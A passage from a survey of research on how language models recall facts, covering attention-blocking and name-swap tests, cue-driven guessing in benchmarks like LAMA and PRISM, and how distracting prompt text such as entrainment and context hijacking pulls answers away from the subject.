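The divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing. It reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, when no word has a nonzero probability in both lists. In the invented Colosseum example, removing the subject's contribution lowered "Italy" from 95% to 27% and raised "France" from 5% to 73%, a divergence of 0.28. Halving the contribution left "Italy" as the most likely answer at 73%, and the divergence was only 0.05. A shift away from the right answer and an equally large shift between two wrong answers give the same divergence.

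Cheang and colleagues sorted false answers into associated and unassociated hallucinations, using the average divergence for correct answers as the cut-off. In Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of 8,787 false answers (16%) exceeded it. This cut-off is demanding, since some correct answers must also fall below it. An "unassociated" answer may therefore still depend on the subject to some extent, possibly as much as many correct answers do.

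A small shift doesn't prove that the model ignored the subject. As with a low attention weight, the information may have reached the answer indirectly, through later words. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) shows this problem in a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Blocking the last position from attending to the question lowered accuracy only from 59% to 53%. The paper's explanation is that punctuation and other tokens after the question had already picked up its content.

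Other parts of the model may also make up for what the block removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same after disabling single heads in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected. So a head can matter in a normal run even if removing it changes little.

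A large shift can overstate the subject's role. When a researcher blocks a name by setting its attention weight to zero, the head redistributes that weight among the other tokens. In the famous prompt above, blocking the name raises the start token from 0.75 to 0.88 and "born" from 0.10 to 0.12, so the head takes more from "born" than it normally would. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) used blocking to study how models take up a value shown in the prompt. In one case, blocking had 3.4 times the effect of leaving the value out, so blocking must have disrupted something else as well.

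### Swapping the subject

Replacing the name avoids both problems, because the model runs normally and the name can affect the answer in all the ways it usually would. It also works with commercial models that researchers can query but not inspect. To separate the failures described earlier, an experimenter needs two kinds of replacement. For "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", the first would be another English-sounding name, and the second would be a name with a clearly different form, perhaps a Japanese one.

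| What the model used | Answer after a swap for a similar name | Answer after a swap for a different kind of name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the name | Same | Same |
| Only the form of the name | Same | Usually changes |
| Something stored about the subject | Usually changes | Usually changes |

If the model still answers "Portland" after both swaps, it took the answer from the wording. One swap of each kind is not enough, since two people may share an attribute. Suppose a model looks up every person separately and answers "actor" for 50% of them, "politician" for 30% and "singer" for 20%. Two people picked at random then get the same answer 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). Only agreement well above this level suggests that the model neglects the name. Comparing the full probabilities also helps, because the top answer can stay the same while its probability falls from 90% to 30%.

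The test can't show how the name affected the answer, because the new name may differ from the old one in length, in the gender it suggests and in how well the model knows it, and any of these could change the answer. It also can't identify false answers. If the question is where Obama was born, the correct answer "Honolulu" would disappear after a swap just as the wrong answer "Chicago" would.

### Is attention an explanation?

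In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if they do, words with large weights should also matter by other measures, and moving the weight to other words should change the prediction. They tested both ideas mainly on BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, with a single attention mechanism applied afterwards. The tasks included judging film reviews, classifying medical records and answering questions.

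To test the first idea, they deleted one word at a time, a method similar to the swap, and recorded how much the output changed. The correlation between these changes and the attention weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the dataset, where 1 would be perfect agreement. To test the second, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the network gave the review a score of 0.01 both times. In some cases, such as medical records that did indicate diabetes, moving the attention changed the prediction.

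Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network learns to compute its attention weights together with its other parts, whereas Jain and Wallace had inserted weights that no trained network had produced, separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On one news dataset, giving every word equal weight lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960, which helps explain why moving the weights there had little effect.

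They then trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This worked, though the trained weights could not differ from the originals as much as the ones inserted by hand. To test whether the original weights contained useful information, they gave the weights to a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the alternative ones and 0.40 with equal weights.

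Both sides have a point, because they expect different things of an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes what the model did. They accept the evidence of weak correlations and concede that alternative weights should worry anyone who wants a faithful explanation. Determining whether an answer depended on the subject requires a faithful explanation, so a large weight on the name is a reason to run an intervention but can't replace one.

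*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate was mostly about simple classifiers with one attention mechanism, unlike transformers. But one of Jain and Wallace's explanations also applies to transformers. By the time a network applies attention, the vector at each position already contains information from other words, so attention to a position is not the same as attention to the word there. In a transformer, this mixing happens again in every layer.

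In transformers too, the attention weight on an input does not always reflect how much that input affects the output. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examined a small transformer trained on a number theory problem, with numbers labelled by position as inputs. Changing the input at position 31 affected the output most, although that position received almost no attention. Position 11 was one of the two positions that received the most attention, but its effect was not among the ten largest.

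### Position and length

Comparing attention for correct and false answers is also difficult because the two groups may differ in ways that affect attention. The best evidence comes from vision-language models, where researchers measure attention to parts of an image instead of to a name.

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani et al., 2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 5,000 photographs and measured the model's attention to the image as it named each object. On average, the model attended to the image more when it named objects that were really in the picture than when it named invented ones. But at most positions in the description, it attended to the image as much or more when it named invented objects. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Here it happens because attention to the image declines as a description goes on, and the model tends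 to mention real objects early and invented ones late.

In a hypothetical example, attention to the image is 0.30 for real objects and 0.32 for invented ones early in the text, and 0.10 and 0.12 late in the text. Invented objects get more attention at both positions, but if 80% of the real objects and only 20% of the invented ones come early, real objects have the higher overall average, 0.26 compared with 0.16. Repetition had a similar effect in the experiment, because the first mention of an object draws more attention to the image than later ones, and real objects are repeated more often. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and invented objects largely disappeared.

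In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) tracked attention through the layers of LLaVA-1.5 as it answered whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The right answer was no, but the model answered "Yes" with a probability of 58%. Attention to the image peaked at the layer that produced the false answer. In a larger set of false answers, they checked what the model would have answered at the layer with the most attention to the image, and only 7.7% of these answers were right. This figure is low partly because they selected cases in which the final answer was wrong. But at the layer where attention varied least between neighbouring parts of the image, 43% were right, so the selection can't account for the whole result.

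Both studies concern vision-language models, and neither measured attention to the subject of a factual question. Short prompts with a fixed template also leave less room for such effects than long descriptions do. Still, names differ in token count, and templates differ in where they put the name and how many words follow it. Gu and colleagues found that fewer heads meet their definition of a sink as the input gets longer, so length alone can change how a model distributes attention. If obscure names tend to split into more tokens, length could explain part of a difference between well-known and obscure subjects.

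### What a careful study should report

A study of subject attention should state which layers and heads it measured, how it combined the tokens of a name, and how it treated the first token and any built-in sink. It should report contributions as well as weights, and results for individual heads as well as averages. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) found that only a few heads carried a signal about errors and that averaging over all heads largely hid it, though it measured attention to preceding tokens, not specifically to a subject.

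Experiments that block attention need controls. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026), which looked for heads that link a cultural item to a group of people, is a good example. It blocked the link for the right group and, for comparison, for an unrelated one, repeated the test with random heads, and corrected the statistics for the number of models tested. Researchers who try to redirect attention without blocking it should also confirm that it moved. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) verified that 16–24% of the attention had shifted before testing whether the model's behaviour changed as predicted.

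A study should compare correct and false answers within groups that share the same relation and template and have names of similar length in the same position, and it should report results for each group as well as the total. If it sorts answers by a cut-off, it should show the full spread of values for correct and false answers, so that readers can see how many lie near the cut-off. It should also include a swap test with names of similar and different form, and state how much agreement to expect by chance. Other researchers can repeat the swap test even on models whose internals they can't see.

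## Can a model give the right answer without knowing the fact?

Models give right answers without knowing the facts often enough to distort tests of factual knowledge. LAMA, a benchmark from 2019, turns facts from databases into sentences with a blank, such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___". BERT filled in about 30% of the blanks correctly without training for the task, and LAMA's creators speculated that such models might become an alternative to databases. Later studies found that BERT could get a good part of this score without knowing the facts.

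### Clues in the name

Poerner and colleagues noticed that BERT was guessing actors' native languages from their names, and measured how much such guessing added to its LAMA score. They first deleted every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by" (Fiat). This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

For relations such as nationality and birthplace, they then gave BERT each part of a person's name separately, in prompts like "Jean is a common name in the following language". They deleted the original question if the right answer was among the top three completions for either part. This removed 58% of the questions about native languages.

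On the remaining questions, the smaller version of BERT scored 20%, down from 29%. Most of the drop came from removing questions with lexical overlap, partly because the person-name filter covers only a few relations. A control experiment suggests that the remaining questions are probably not just harder. Poerner and colleagues replaced the name with a vector that identifies the person without spelling it out, taken from a separate model trained on Wikipedia. With this vector, BERT scored 29% on the full benchmark and 28% on the filtered one.

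How much a name reveals also depends on how precise the answer has to be. In Inoshita's comparison, GPT-4.1-mini with its best prompt beat the simple letter-based classifier by 30 percentage points when both chose among 99 nationalities. When they chose among 14 world regions, its lead shrank to 7 points (75% compared with 68%). Passing a test that accepts broad answers is therefore weak evidence that a model knows anything about the person.

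### Clues in the wording

A model can also get the right answer from the wording of a question alone, if the answers that wording makes likely are common in the test. In LAMA, a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would score 22% on average, not far below BERT.

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a second test with the same 41 relations as LAMA, in which every correct answer to a relation is equally common. The larger version of BERT scored 30% on LAMA but only 16% on the new test. The five answers it gave most often for each relation made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and still made up 52% on the new test, even though the five most common correct answers there covered only 8% of the questions.

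Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, leaving prompts like "___ was born in ___", and compared BERT's predictions with and without it. The two sets of predictions had a correlation above 0.6 for more than half of the relations. They call this behaviour "guided guessing", in which the model guesses from common answers suggested by the wording, and the subject moderately influences its choice. The tendency to answer from the wording is known as prompt bias.

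Prompt bias also casts doubt on attempts to find better prompts. On LAMA's questions about where people worked, BERT scored 11% with the prompt "used to work in" and 40% with "was born in". The second prompt is about the wrong fact, but the places BERT tends to predict after it happen to match the answers in the test.

Still, most of BERT's 16% on the balanced test must come from the subject, through stored facts or clues in the name, because always giving the same answer would score less than 2%. Part of the drop could be because the balanced test contains more rare answers, which BERT is less likely to have learned. A correlation across a whole relation also doesn't show that any particular answer ignored the subject.

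### Default answers

Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *X-FACTR*, extended the LAMA approach to 23 languages. They found that when the multilingual version of BERT made errors, it often defaulted to one common answer, which varied with the language. It tended to give Athens as a location in Greek, and in Spanish it gave the flute as most musicians' instrument.

Half of the facts that the model got right were ones it answered correctly in only one language. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to facts that appear mainly in texts in that language. The model answered only 3% correctly in more than five languages, and in most of these cases the answer was part of the subject's name, so a model could copy it from the question.

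Newer models also have default answers, though not for every kind of question. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for the birthplaces of basketball players. It kept repeating the same wrong cities, giving only 13 different cities for every 100 wrong answers. The wrong cities were also much better known than the right ones, with a median of 186 links from Wikipedia pages in different languages, compared with 75.

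When the model named the wrong director for a film, 79% of its answers were distinct, and the typical wrong director was less well known than the right one. Cities naturally recur more often than directors. But the model also knew least about the basketball players, which fits the idea that it gives default answers when it has little other information.

### How PRISM sorts answers

These studies show that cues raise scores, but a researcher who wants to examine recall inside a model needs to know which answers came from cues. Saynova and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2025) developed a method for this called PRISM, which applies three tests to a model's completions.

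**Does the completion state a fact?** A prompt about a birthplace should produce a place name, not "the" or "a".

PRISM checks whether a model is confident in an answer by wording each question in several ways. The same answer must be among the model's top three predictions for at least five of the wordings. An answer that appears for only one wording counts as a guess.

PRISM uses three filters to check whether lexical overlap, name bias or prompt bias could explain the answer. The name filter is similar to the one used for BERT, and the prompt filter replaces the subject with a generic word such as "He", "She" or "It". PRISM also estimates whether the model knows the subject from the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page in 2019, with a threshold of 1,000.

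The third test is necessary because consistency alone doesn't show knowledge. A model may well give the same country for an invented person however the question is worded. From the three tests, PRISM derives four scenarios:

| Scenario | How PRISM collects examples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences that continue with an ordinary word | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" |
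| Guesswork | Little-known real subjects, with an answer that appears for one wording only | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" |
| Heuristics recall | Invented subjects, with a confident answer that exactly one type of cue can explain | "Ha Songmin, who has a citizenship of" → "South" (Korea) |
| Exact fact recall | Better-known real subjects, with a confident, correct answer that no filter flags | "Palermo is the capital of" → "Sicily" |

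Guesses can also be right. GPT-2 XL completed "Haydn Bendall is originally from" with "England", which is correct because Bendall comes from Essex. Someone who checked only whether answers are true could mistake this for recall.

Saynova and colleagues created the invented subjects with an online name generator. For people, they used 1,000 fantasy names and 200 each that sounded German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese.

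The researchers built separate datasets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B because each model has its own biases and knowledge. The datasets cover seven relations, including birthplace, citizenship and field of work. Only 191 facts passed every test for exact recall for GPT-2 XL, 580 for Llama 2 7B and 601 for Llama 2 13B. Most of these facts appear in several wordings, so the 1,322 exact-recall examples for GPT-2 XL are far from independent.

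### What was in CounterFact

Earlier researchers, including Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues, studied recall using CounterFact, a dataset of factual prompts. They kept the prompts that the model completed correctly and assumed that it had recalled the facts. Saynova and colleagues applied their filters to the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly.

They flagged 510 of these as likely to rest on heuristics: 335 for prompt bias, 155 for name bias and 20 for both. They also found about 365 prompts whose subjects had so few page views that the model probably hadn't memorised the fact. The two groups share 172 prompts, so together they cover about 703, or 58% of the dataset. Only about 478 prompts looked like exact recall, and some of those could be guesses, because the confidence test needs several wordings of each fact and CounterFact has only one.

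Some prompts practically contain the answer. The expected answer is "hockey" for a prompt ending in "plays the sport of ice" and "physics" for one about the field of "quantum". Prompts ending in "is affiliated with the religion of" always have the answer "Islam". Eight prompts contain the word "not", so the completion marked as correct makes the sentence false. For example, "French" is marked as correct for "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the".

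A filter can only show that a cue could have produced the answer. To get more direct evidence, Saynova and colleagues added noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and measured how much less likely the answer became. The answer's probability tended to fall less when the filter had flagged the prompt for prompt bias (correlation −0.41). For 22 prompts, the noise made the answer more likely, and the filter had flagged 18 of these. So the filter picks out answers that depend less on the subject, though far from perfectly.

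### What differs inside the model

Causal tracing gave different results for the four scenarios. In exact recall, the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token stood out, as Meng and colleagues had also found. They did not stand out in generic language modelling. There, and in guesswork, late layers at the last position mattered most. In heuristics recall, no single position dominated.

Saynova and colleagues then combined 330 examples of exact recall with 340 of heuristics recall and 330 of guesswork. The average again peaked at the subject's last token, although 67% of the sample was not exact recall. One group with a strong effect can produce such a peak by itself. If restoring a vector recovered 30% of the lost probability in a third of the examples and nothing in the rest, the average would be 10% at that point and close to zero elsewhere. They don't claim that this explains the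 earlier results, but a peak in the average doesn't show that most of the answers came from exact recall.

They also used attention knockout on GPT-2 XL, blocking the last position from attending to other words across bands of nine layers. The table gives the approximate largest drop in the answer's probability.

| Scenario | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15% |
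| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | Almost none | 20% |
| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

Geva and colleagues had reported drops of up to 60% and 45% for the same two kinds of block. Saynova and colleagues suggest that these figures average cases of exact recall with cases of guesswork. The first figure is exactly halfway between the figures for the two scenarios, and the second is closer to the one for guesswork.

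All the prompts begin with the subject, so the harm from blocking the first position, whatever word is there, could inflate the 80%. But generic sentences also begin with their subject and lost only 7%, so position alone probably explains little of the difference.

The 40% drop for guesswork shows that an answer can depend on the subject even when the model doesn't know the fact, so this dependence is not enough to establish recall. For example, "Joseph Clay" sounds English, so "Ohio" is a more natural guess for him than for someone called Hirashima.

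In heuristics recall, the MLPs in late layers at the last position appear to produce the answer. Blocking the subject left the answer's probability almost unchanged on average, but the effect differed between two kinds of cue. When the wording could explain the answer, blocking the subject made that answer clearly more likely, so the invented name had been making the model less likely to give its default answer. When the name could explain the answer, the probability fell slightly.

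That small fall is surprising, because GPT-2 XL needs information from a Japanese-sounding name to connect it with Japan. Saynova and colleagues leave open why the fall is so small. Information about the name may have reached the last position through the words in between, or in layers outside the blocked band.

### Telling the scenarios apart automatically

Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise the scenario from causal tracing results at the subject's first and last tokens and the prompt's last token. It was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% for guessing.

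For GPT-2 XL, the network correctly classified 180 of 250 examples of exact recall and mislabelled 52 as heuristics recall. It correctly classified 227 of the 250 generic sentences but only 138 of the 250 guesses, and mislabelled most of the other guesses as heuristics recall or generic language.

The accuracy may overstate how well the method would work on new questions. Exact recall uses better-known subjects and heuristics recall uses invented ones, so a network could score well by detecting unfamiliar names rather than how the model answers. Many test facts also appear in the training data, unless all wordings of a fact are kept in the same set.

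### How reliable the labels are

The filters miss some cues. No filter explained 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident answers about invented subjects, though the model can't have stored any facts about them. It linked "Adolphe Trudeau" to Quebec, presumably because of the Canadian politicians named Trudeau, and "Roch Chagnon" to anthropology, the field of Napoleon Chagnon. More than half of the unexplained answers concerned capital cities, for which PRISM has no name filter. PRISM leaves these answers out of heuristics recall, but the same gaps could lead it to count a lucky guess about a real subject as exact recall. The page-view threshold is meant to prevent this.

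Page views are an imperfect proxy for knowledge, because they measure interest in a subject rather than how often a given fact about it appears in the training text. Even a famous person's country of origin may rarely appear there. Ni and colleagues compared three predictors of correct answers: how well known the subject is, how well known the right answer is, and how often the two appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The third correlated most strongly with accuracy. "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" (Singapore) counts as exact recall with 1,418 page views, not far above the threshold.

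*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy depends on how often the name used in the question occurs, as well as on how often the subject appears under all its names. The total is a good guide for a subject's usual name, but for less common names it hides differences that a page-view count would also miss.

The confidence test also leaves differences in answer probability within each scenario. When Saynova and colleagues repeated causal tracing on answers with low probabilities, the last position mattered more. Some of the contrast between exact recall and guesswork may therefore come from how probable the answers are, not from a different way of finding them. The results cover only English prompts that begin with the subject, so they may not hold for a prompt such as "The birthplace of Astrid Lindgren is".

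### Shortcuts in newer models

Shortcuts also affect questions that require two facts, including in larger models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a prompt that asks where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born and ends in "the country of". A model could recall that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. It could also answer "United States" because the country is often mentioned near Johansson's name or after the words "the country of".

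Yang and colleagues kept only questions whose subject and answer never appear together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents, to rule out the association with the name. They also replaced the name with "the person" and excluded any question the model still answered correctly, to rule out guesses from the wording. They counted only cases where the model could answer both component questions. With these safeguards, models succeeded about a third as often as on a comparable set without them.

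GPT-4o combined the two facts correctly in only 7.6% of cases when it had to answer directly, but in 92.8% when it could write out intermediate steps. The direct success rate was 84.5% when the intermediate fact was a country and 5.7% when it was a year, and most of the questions involved years.

A model can also know the facts and still answer from a cue. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models of 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" They also asked for each length separately. The models would have been right more often if they had compared the numbers they gave.

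To find out what the models used instead, Lehmann and colleagues balanced the questions so that each cue pointed to the right answer half the time. The order of the items had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model preferred. Models were also about 10–25% more likely to be right when the larger item was the more famous.

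For the smallest models, a simple predictor that saw only cues such as fame anticipated their choices better than the figures the models themselves gave. The largest models relied more on their figures, and all the models relied on them more when they wrote out their reasoning. A model that can state the length of the Nile may still choose it as the longer river because the Nile is famous.

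## Which cues in the surrounding text pull an answer away from the subject?

Most prompts contain more than a question, and earlier messages, a retrieved document or a stray sentence may come before it. The last position can attend to all of this text, so a model can take its answer from text unrelated to the subject, as well as from the question's wording or the form of a name. Researchers study this by asking the same question with and without the added text and comparing the answers.

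### Words that have already appeared

The simplest effect is that any token in the prompt becomes more likely to come up again. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They took facts from LRE, a dataset of simple relations, and placed one of four kinds of text before each question. For "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the versions were:

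| Kind of text | Example | Word that may distract |
|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | white |
| Irrelevant | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Ottawa |
| Random | "Promotion" | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | "On the inside, bananas are green." | green |

In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the distracting word became more likely, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Meaning can't explain the whole effect, because "promotion" has no connection with mangoes. But meaning does affect the size of the increase, since false statements raised the probability of their distracting word more than true ones did.

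These words usually started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, so even a hundredfold increase often leaves them unlikely. Whether the answer changes depends on how far ahead the right answer was. In Llama 3.1 8B, with distracting text in the prompt, the right answer led the distracting word by an average of 7.7 logits for capital cities, but by only 1.0 for the inside colour of fruit. A lead of 7.7 logits makes the right answer about 2,000 times as likely as the distracting word, while a lead of 1.0 makes it less than three times as likely.

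Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B a switch that could set its output to zero, and trained the switches to weaken the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. The search selected 36 heads for capital cities and 30 to 110 for each of the 15 relations, or 3–11% of all heads.

In one test, the prompt falsely gave Moscow as the capital of Germany and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" was the model's second most likely answer and "Moscow" the fourth. With the 36 heads switched off, they fell to 53rd and 68th. Across all test questions about capitals, distracting text raised the distracting word's average rank from 1,757 to 38, and switching off the heads lowered it to 1,290. The experiment shows that the heads cause entrainment, but entrainment caused no errors on these questions,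 since the right answer always ranked first, with or without the heads. Switching them off reduced accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by at most about 3%.

Errors do appear when the model has to write a full answer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied whole sentences in 26 models from seven families. One of their prompts puts "Paris is part of France" before "Which country is Tokyo in?" They tested accuracy in six of the models. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much instruction tuning helps, which is further training on following requests:

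| Text before the question | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 79% |
| True statement about another subject | 45% | 73% |
| False statement about the same subject | 22% | 55% |

The last row reflects more than distraction, because "Tokyo is part of France" directly answers the question, and a model that repeats it may be trusting the prompt. Misleading content also seems to explain only part of the decline in base models. If it were the only cause, a false statement about the subject should have caused the larger drop, but Gemma 2 9B fell from 57% to 29% after one and to 8% after a true statement about something else.

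The two studies disagree about how specialised the heads are. Niu and colleagues found a different set for each relation, with some overlap. Liu and Chu also found heads that recur across at least half of the 16 relations they tested. These shared heads make up 2–4% of all heads. Turning them off roughly halved entrainment and raised average accuracy with distracting text from 61% to 65%, but lowered accuracy on questions without such text by 2 points. Turning off the heads specific to each relation almost eliminated entrainment but lowered accuracy on those questions by 7 points, so the heads evidently have some useful function too.

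### The right type of answer from the wrong source

Irrelevant text can also lead a model to an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the prompt "Honda Civic, produced by Honda. The original language of A Secret was". Including the first sentence changes the model's answer from "French" to "Japanese". They call this class-based misgeneralisation, in which the model combines the type of answer, a language, from the question with a feature, Japan, from the irrelevant text.

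The tests covered 39 relations and about 27,600 questions. Each question followed 3,900 different sentences about other relations in turn, making 106 million prompts for each model. The main tests used base versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

Accuracy fell only from 47% to 43% for Llama and from 38% to 35% for Mistral, but the top answer changed in 38% of cases for Llama and 48% for Mistral. Accuracy misses much of the effect because a model can switch from one wrong answer to another, and the irrelevant sentence can even lead it to a right answer.

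Cheng and colleagues attributed an answer to the added text if it was among the top three with the text but not among the top ten without it. Such an answer came first in 25% of prompts for Llama, 27% for Mistral and 34% for Pythia. They examined 500 such answers by hand and found that 82% used a recognisable feature of the added text, 84% were of the type the question asked for, and 71% fit both descriptions.

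If the two properties were independent, we would expect 69% to have both, which is very close to the observed figure. This fits the additive account of recall, in which the question raises the scores of all languages and the mention of Honda raises the scores of many Japanese things, so "Japanese" gets both increases. Chughtai and colleagues described the same kind of sum for the Colosseum, but both parts came from the question in that case.

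Llama 3 70B gave a context-based answer first in 24% of prompts, almost as often as the 8B model did. After "Diarmuid Martin, who holds the position of bishop", it completed "Riga is a twin city of" with "Dublin". Liu and Chu found a related pattern with survey questions about people's values. In larger models, an opinion in the prompt caused a smaller increase in the probability of repeating that opinion, but a larger increase in the probability of other, similar sentences. Larger models may therefore copy irrelevant text less but still pick up its topic.

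Cheng and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the vector at the last position first favours a general word such as "languages" and only later a particular language. This matches what Lu and colleagues saw in a smaller Llama model. Answers from the question and from the irrelevant text both gain strength in the middle layers, even in prompts where one clearly wins.

To compare the two routes, they applied causal tracing to the question's subject and then to the irrelevant text, and measured how much restoring a vector shifted the log-probabilities towards the answer from that source. The figures are the largest effects in 1,000 prompts of each kind.

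| Answer that won | Route from the question's subject | Route from the irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|
| From the question | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| From the irrelevant text | 1.10 | 2.28 |

When the answer followed the irrelevant text, that text's peak effect was almost twice as large as when it didn't, while the subject's peak effect was only a fifth smaller. Peak values don't capture everything that reaches the answer, but these suggest that the model was still using the subject and that the irrelevant text outweighed it. Measuring only attention to the subject would miss most of that difference.

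Attention knockout supports this explanation. Cheng and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the irrelevant text in layers 17 and 24, which seemed to matter most for carrying it. In the prompts where the model had favored the answer from that text, the average probability of that answer fell from 26% to 13%, while that of the question's own answer rose from 9% to 15%. Blocking two random layers lowered the probability of the irrelevant answer only to 21%. The preferred answer switched in 465 of 1,000 prompts and stayed the same in the rest, so other layers must carry some of the influence.

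### Reminders of the wrong answer

The added text in these experiments was about something other than the subject, but a true statement about the subject can also mislead the model. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". If the prompt first states that the tower is not in Chicago, GPT-2 answers "Chicago". *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) calls this context hijacking and compares it to telling a person not to think of an elephant.

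Researchers tested GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and two versions of Gemma on CounterFact, which supplies a true and a false answer for each of its 21,919 prompts. They put a sentence such as "Do not think of Guam" before each prompt, repeating it up to five times, and measured how often the false answer became more likely than the true one. This rate rose sharply after one sentence and further with each repetition. For questions about twin cities, correct statements that a city was not the false answer had the same effect.

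The measure compares only two answers, so a higher share doesn't mean the models would have said "Guam". Contextual entrainment could also explain much of the result, since the false answer appears in the prompt. But Jiang and colleagues also misled the models with words close in meaning to the false answer, such as "France" when the false answer was "French", which goes beyond copying a word and resembles the Honda case.

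They explain it by treating the model as an associative memory, in which each word in the prompt is a partial clue to the answer. In their simplified version, every word is a string of yes-or-no properties, such as 110, and the model has to name a hidden word after seeing others that resemble it. They prove that a transformer with one layer can make as few errors as desired if it sees enough clues. Attention only has to average the clues, and for each clue, a learned matrix then raises the scores of all the words that differ from it in exactly one property.

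Suppose the clues are 110, 101 and 011. The word 111 gets three votes, and no other word gets more than two. If the clues 100, 100, 010 and 001 are added, 000 gets four votes while 111 still has three. The model now answers 000, even though the original clues are all still there.

The proof covers a system that ignores word order, so "not" can't reverse the meaning of a sentence. But among real models, instruction-tuned Gemma took "not" into account to some extent, and it took more elaborate text to mislead Llama 2. The analogy explains why repetition and related words matter, but it doesn't show that large models retrieve facts by counting votes.

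### More famous people and more common combinations

The description of the subject can itself mislead the model. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt about Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist who founded several companies. The model strongly preferred "Elon Musk". Most details in the description also fit Musk, who appears far more often in training text, so they make the wrong name more likely.

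Bhatia and colleagues decoded the final vector into words and found that terms associated with Musk dominated it. To link these terms to the prompt, they replaced individual prompt words with unrelated ones and measured how the probabilities changed. They argue that the description activates associations with someone else, not that the model ignores it. As with "Chicago" for Obama, more attention to the description could make the error worse.

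*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) includes test questions that give the first name "Elon" and ask for the surname. The expected answer is "Ganor", but the model answered "Musk" both with and without a change to its internal vectors meant to make it more truthful.

But one person is weak evidence for a general mechanism. Bhatia and colleagues used models of only 135 million to 1 billion parameters, which may have stored nothing about Ganor. If so, the models guessed "Musk" to fit the clues, and the famous name did not displace any knowledge. Their broader test used 750 examples involving words with two meanings, such as "bank" beside a river. The models made fewer errors when the final vector favoured the intended meaning more strongly (correlation −0.86). Measuring how strongly it does so requires knowing the intended meaning in advance, so this measure can't by itself be used to predict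 an error on a new question.

Other researchers study the same problem under the name knowledge overshadowing, in which a common association hides a rarer one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked OLMo 7B for outstanding female AI scientists. The answer included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men, so it satisfied the condition "AI scientists" but neglected "female". They define overshadowing as occurring when the model's predictions are about the same with or without the neglected condition.

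OLMo's training text is public, so Zhang and colleagues could count mentions. For this question, they found 431 mentions of the common combination and none of the rare one. The model therefore seems to have lacked the knowledge rather than failed to use it. But it also named Fei-Fei Li, a woman who works in AI, so the count must have missed relevant text. Examples like this can suggest overshadowing, but researchers can establish it only if they know that the training data contained the right answer.

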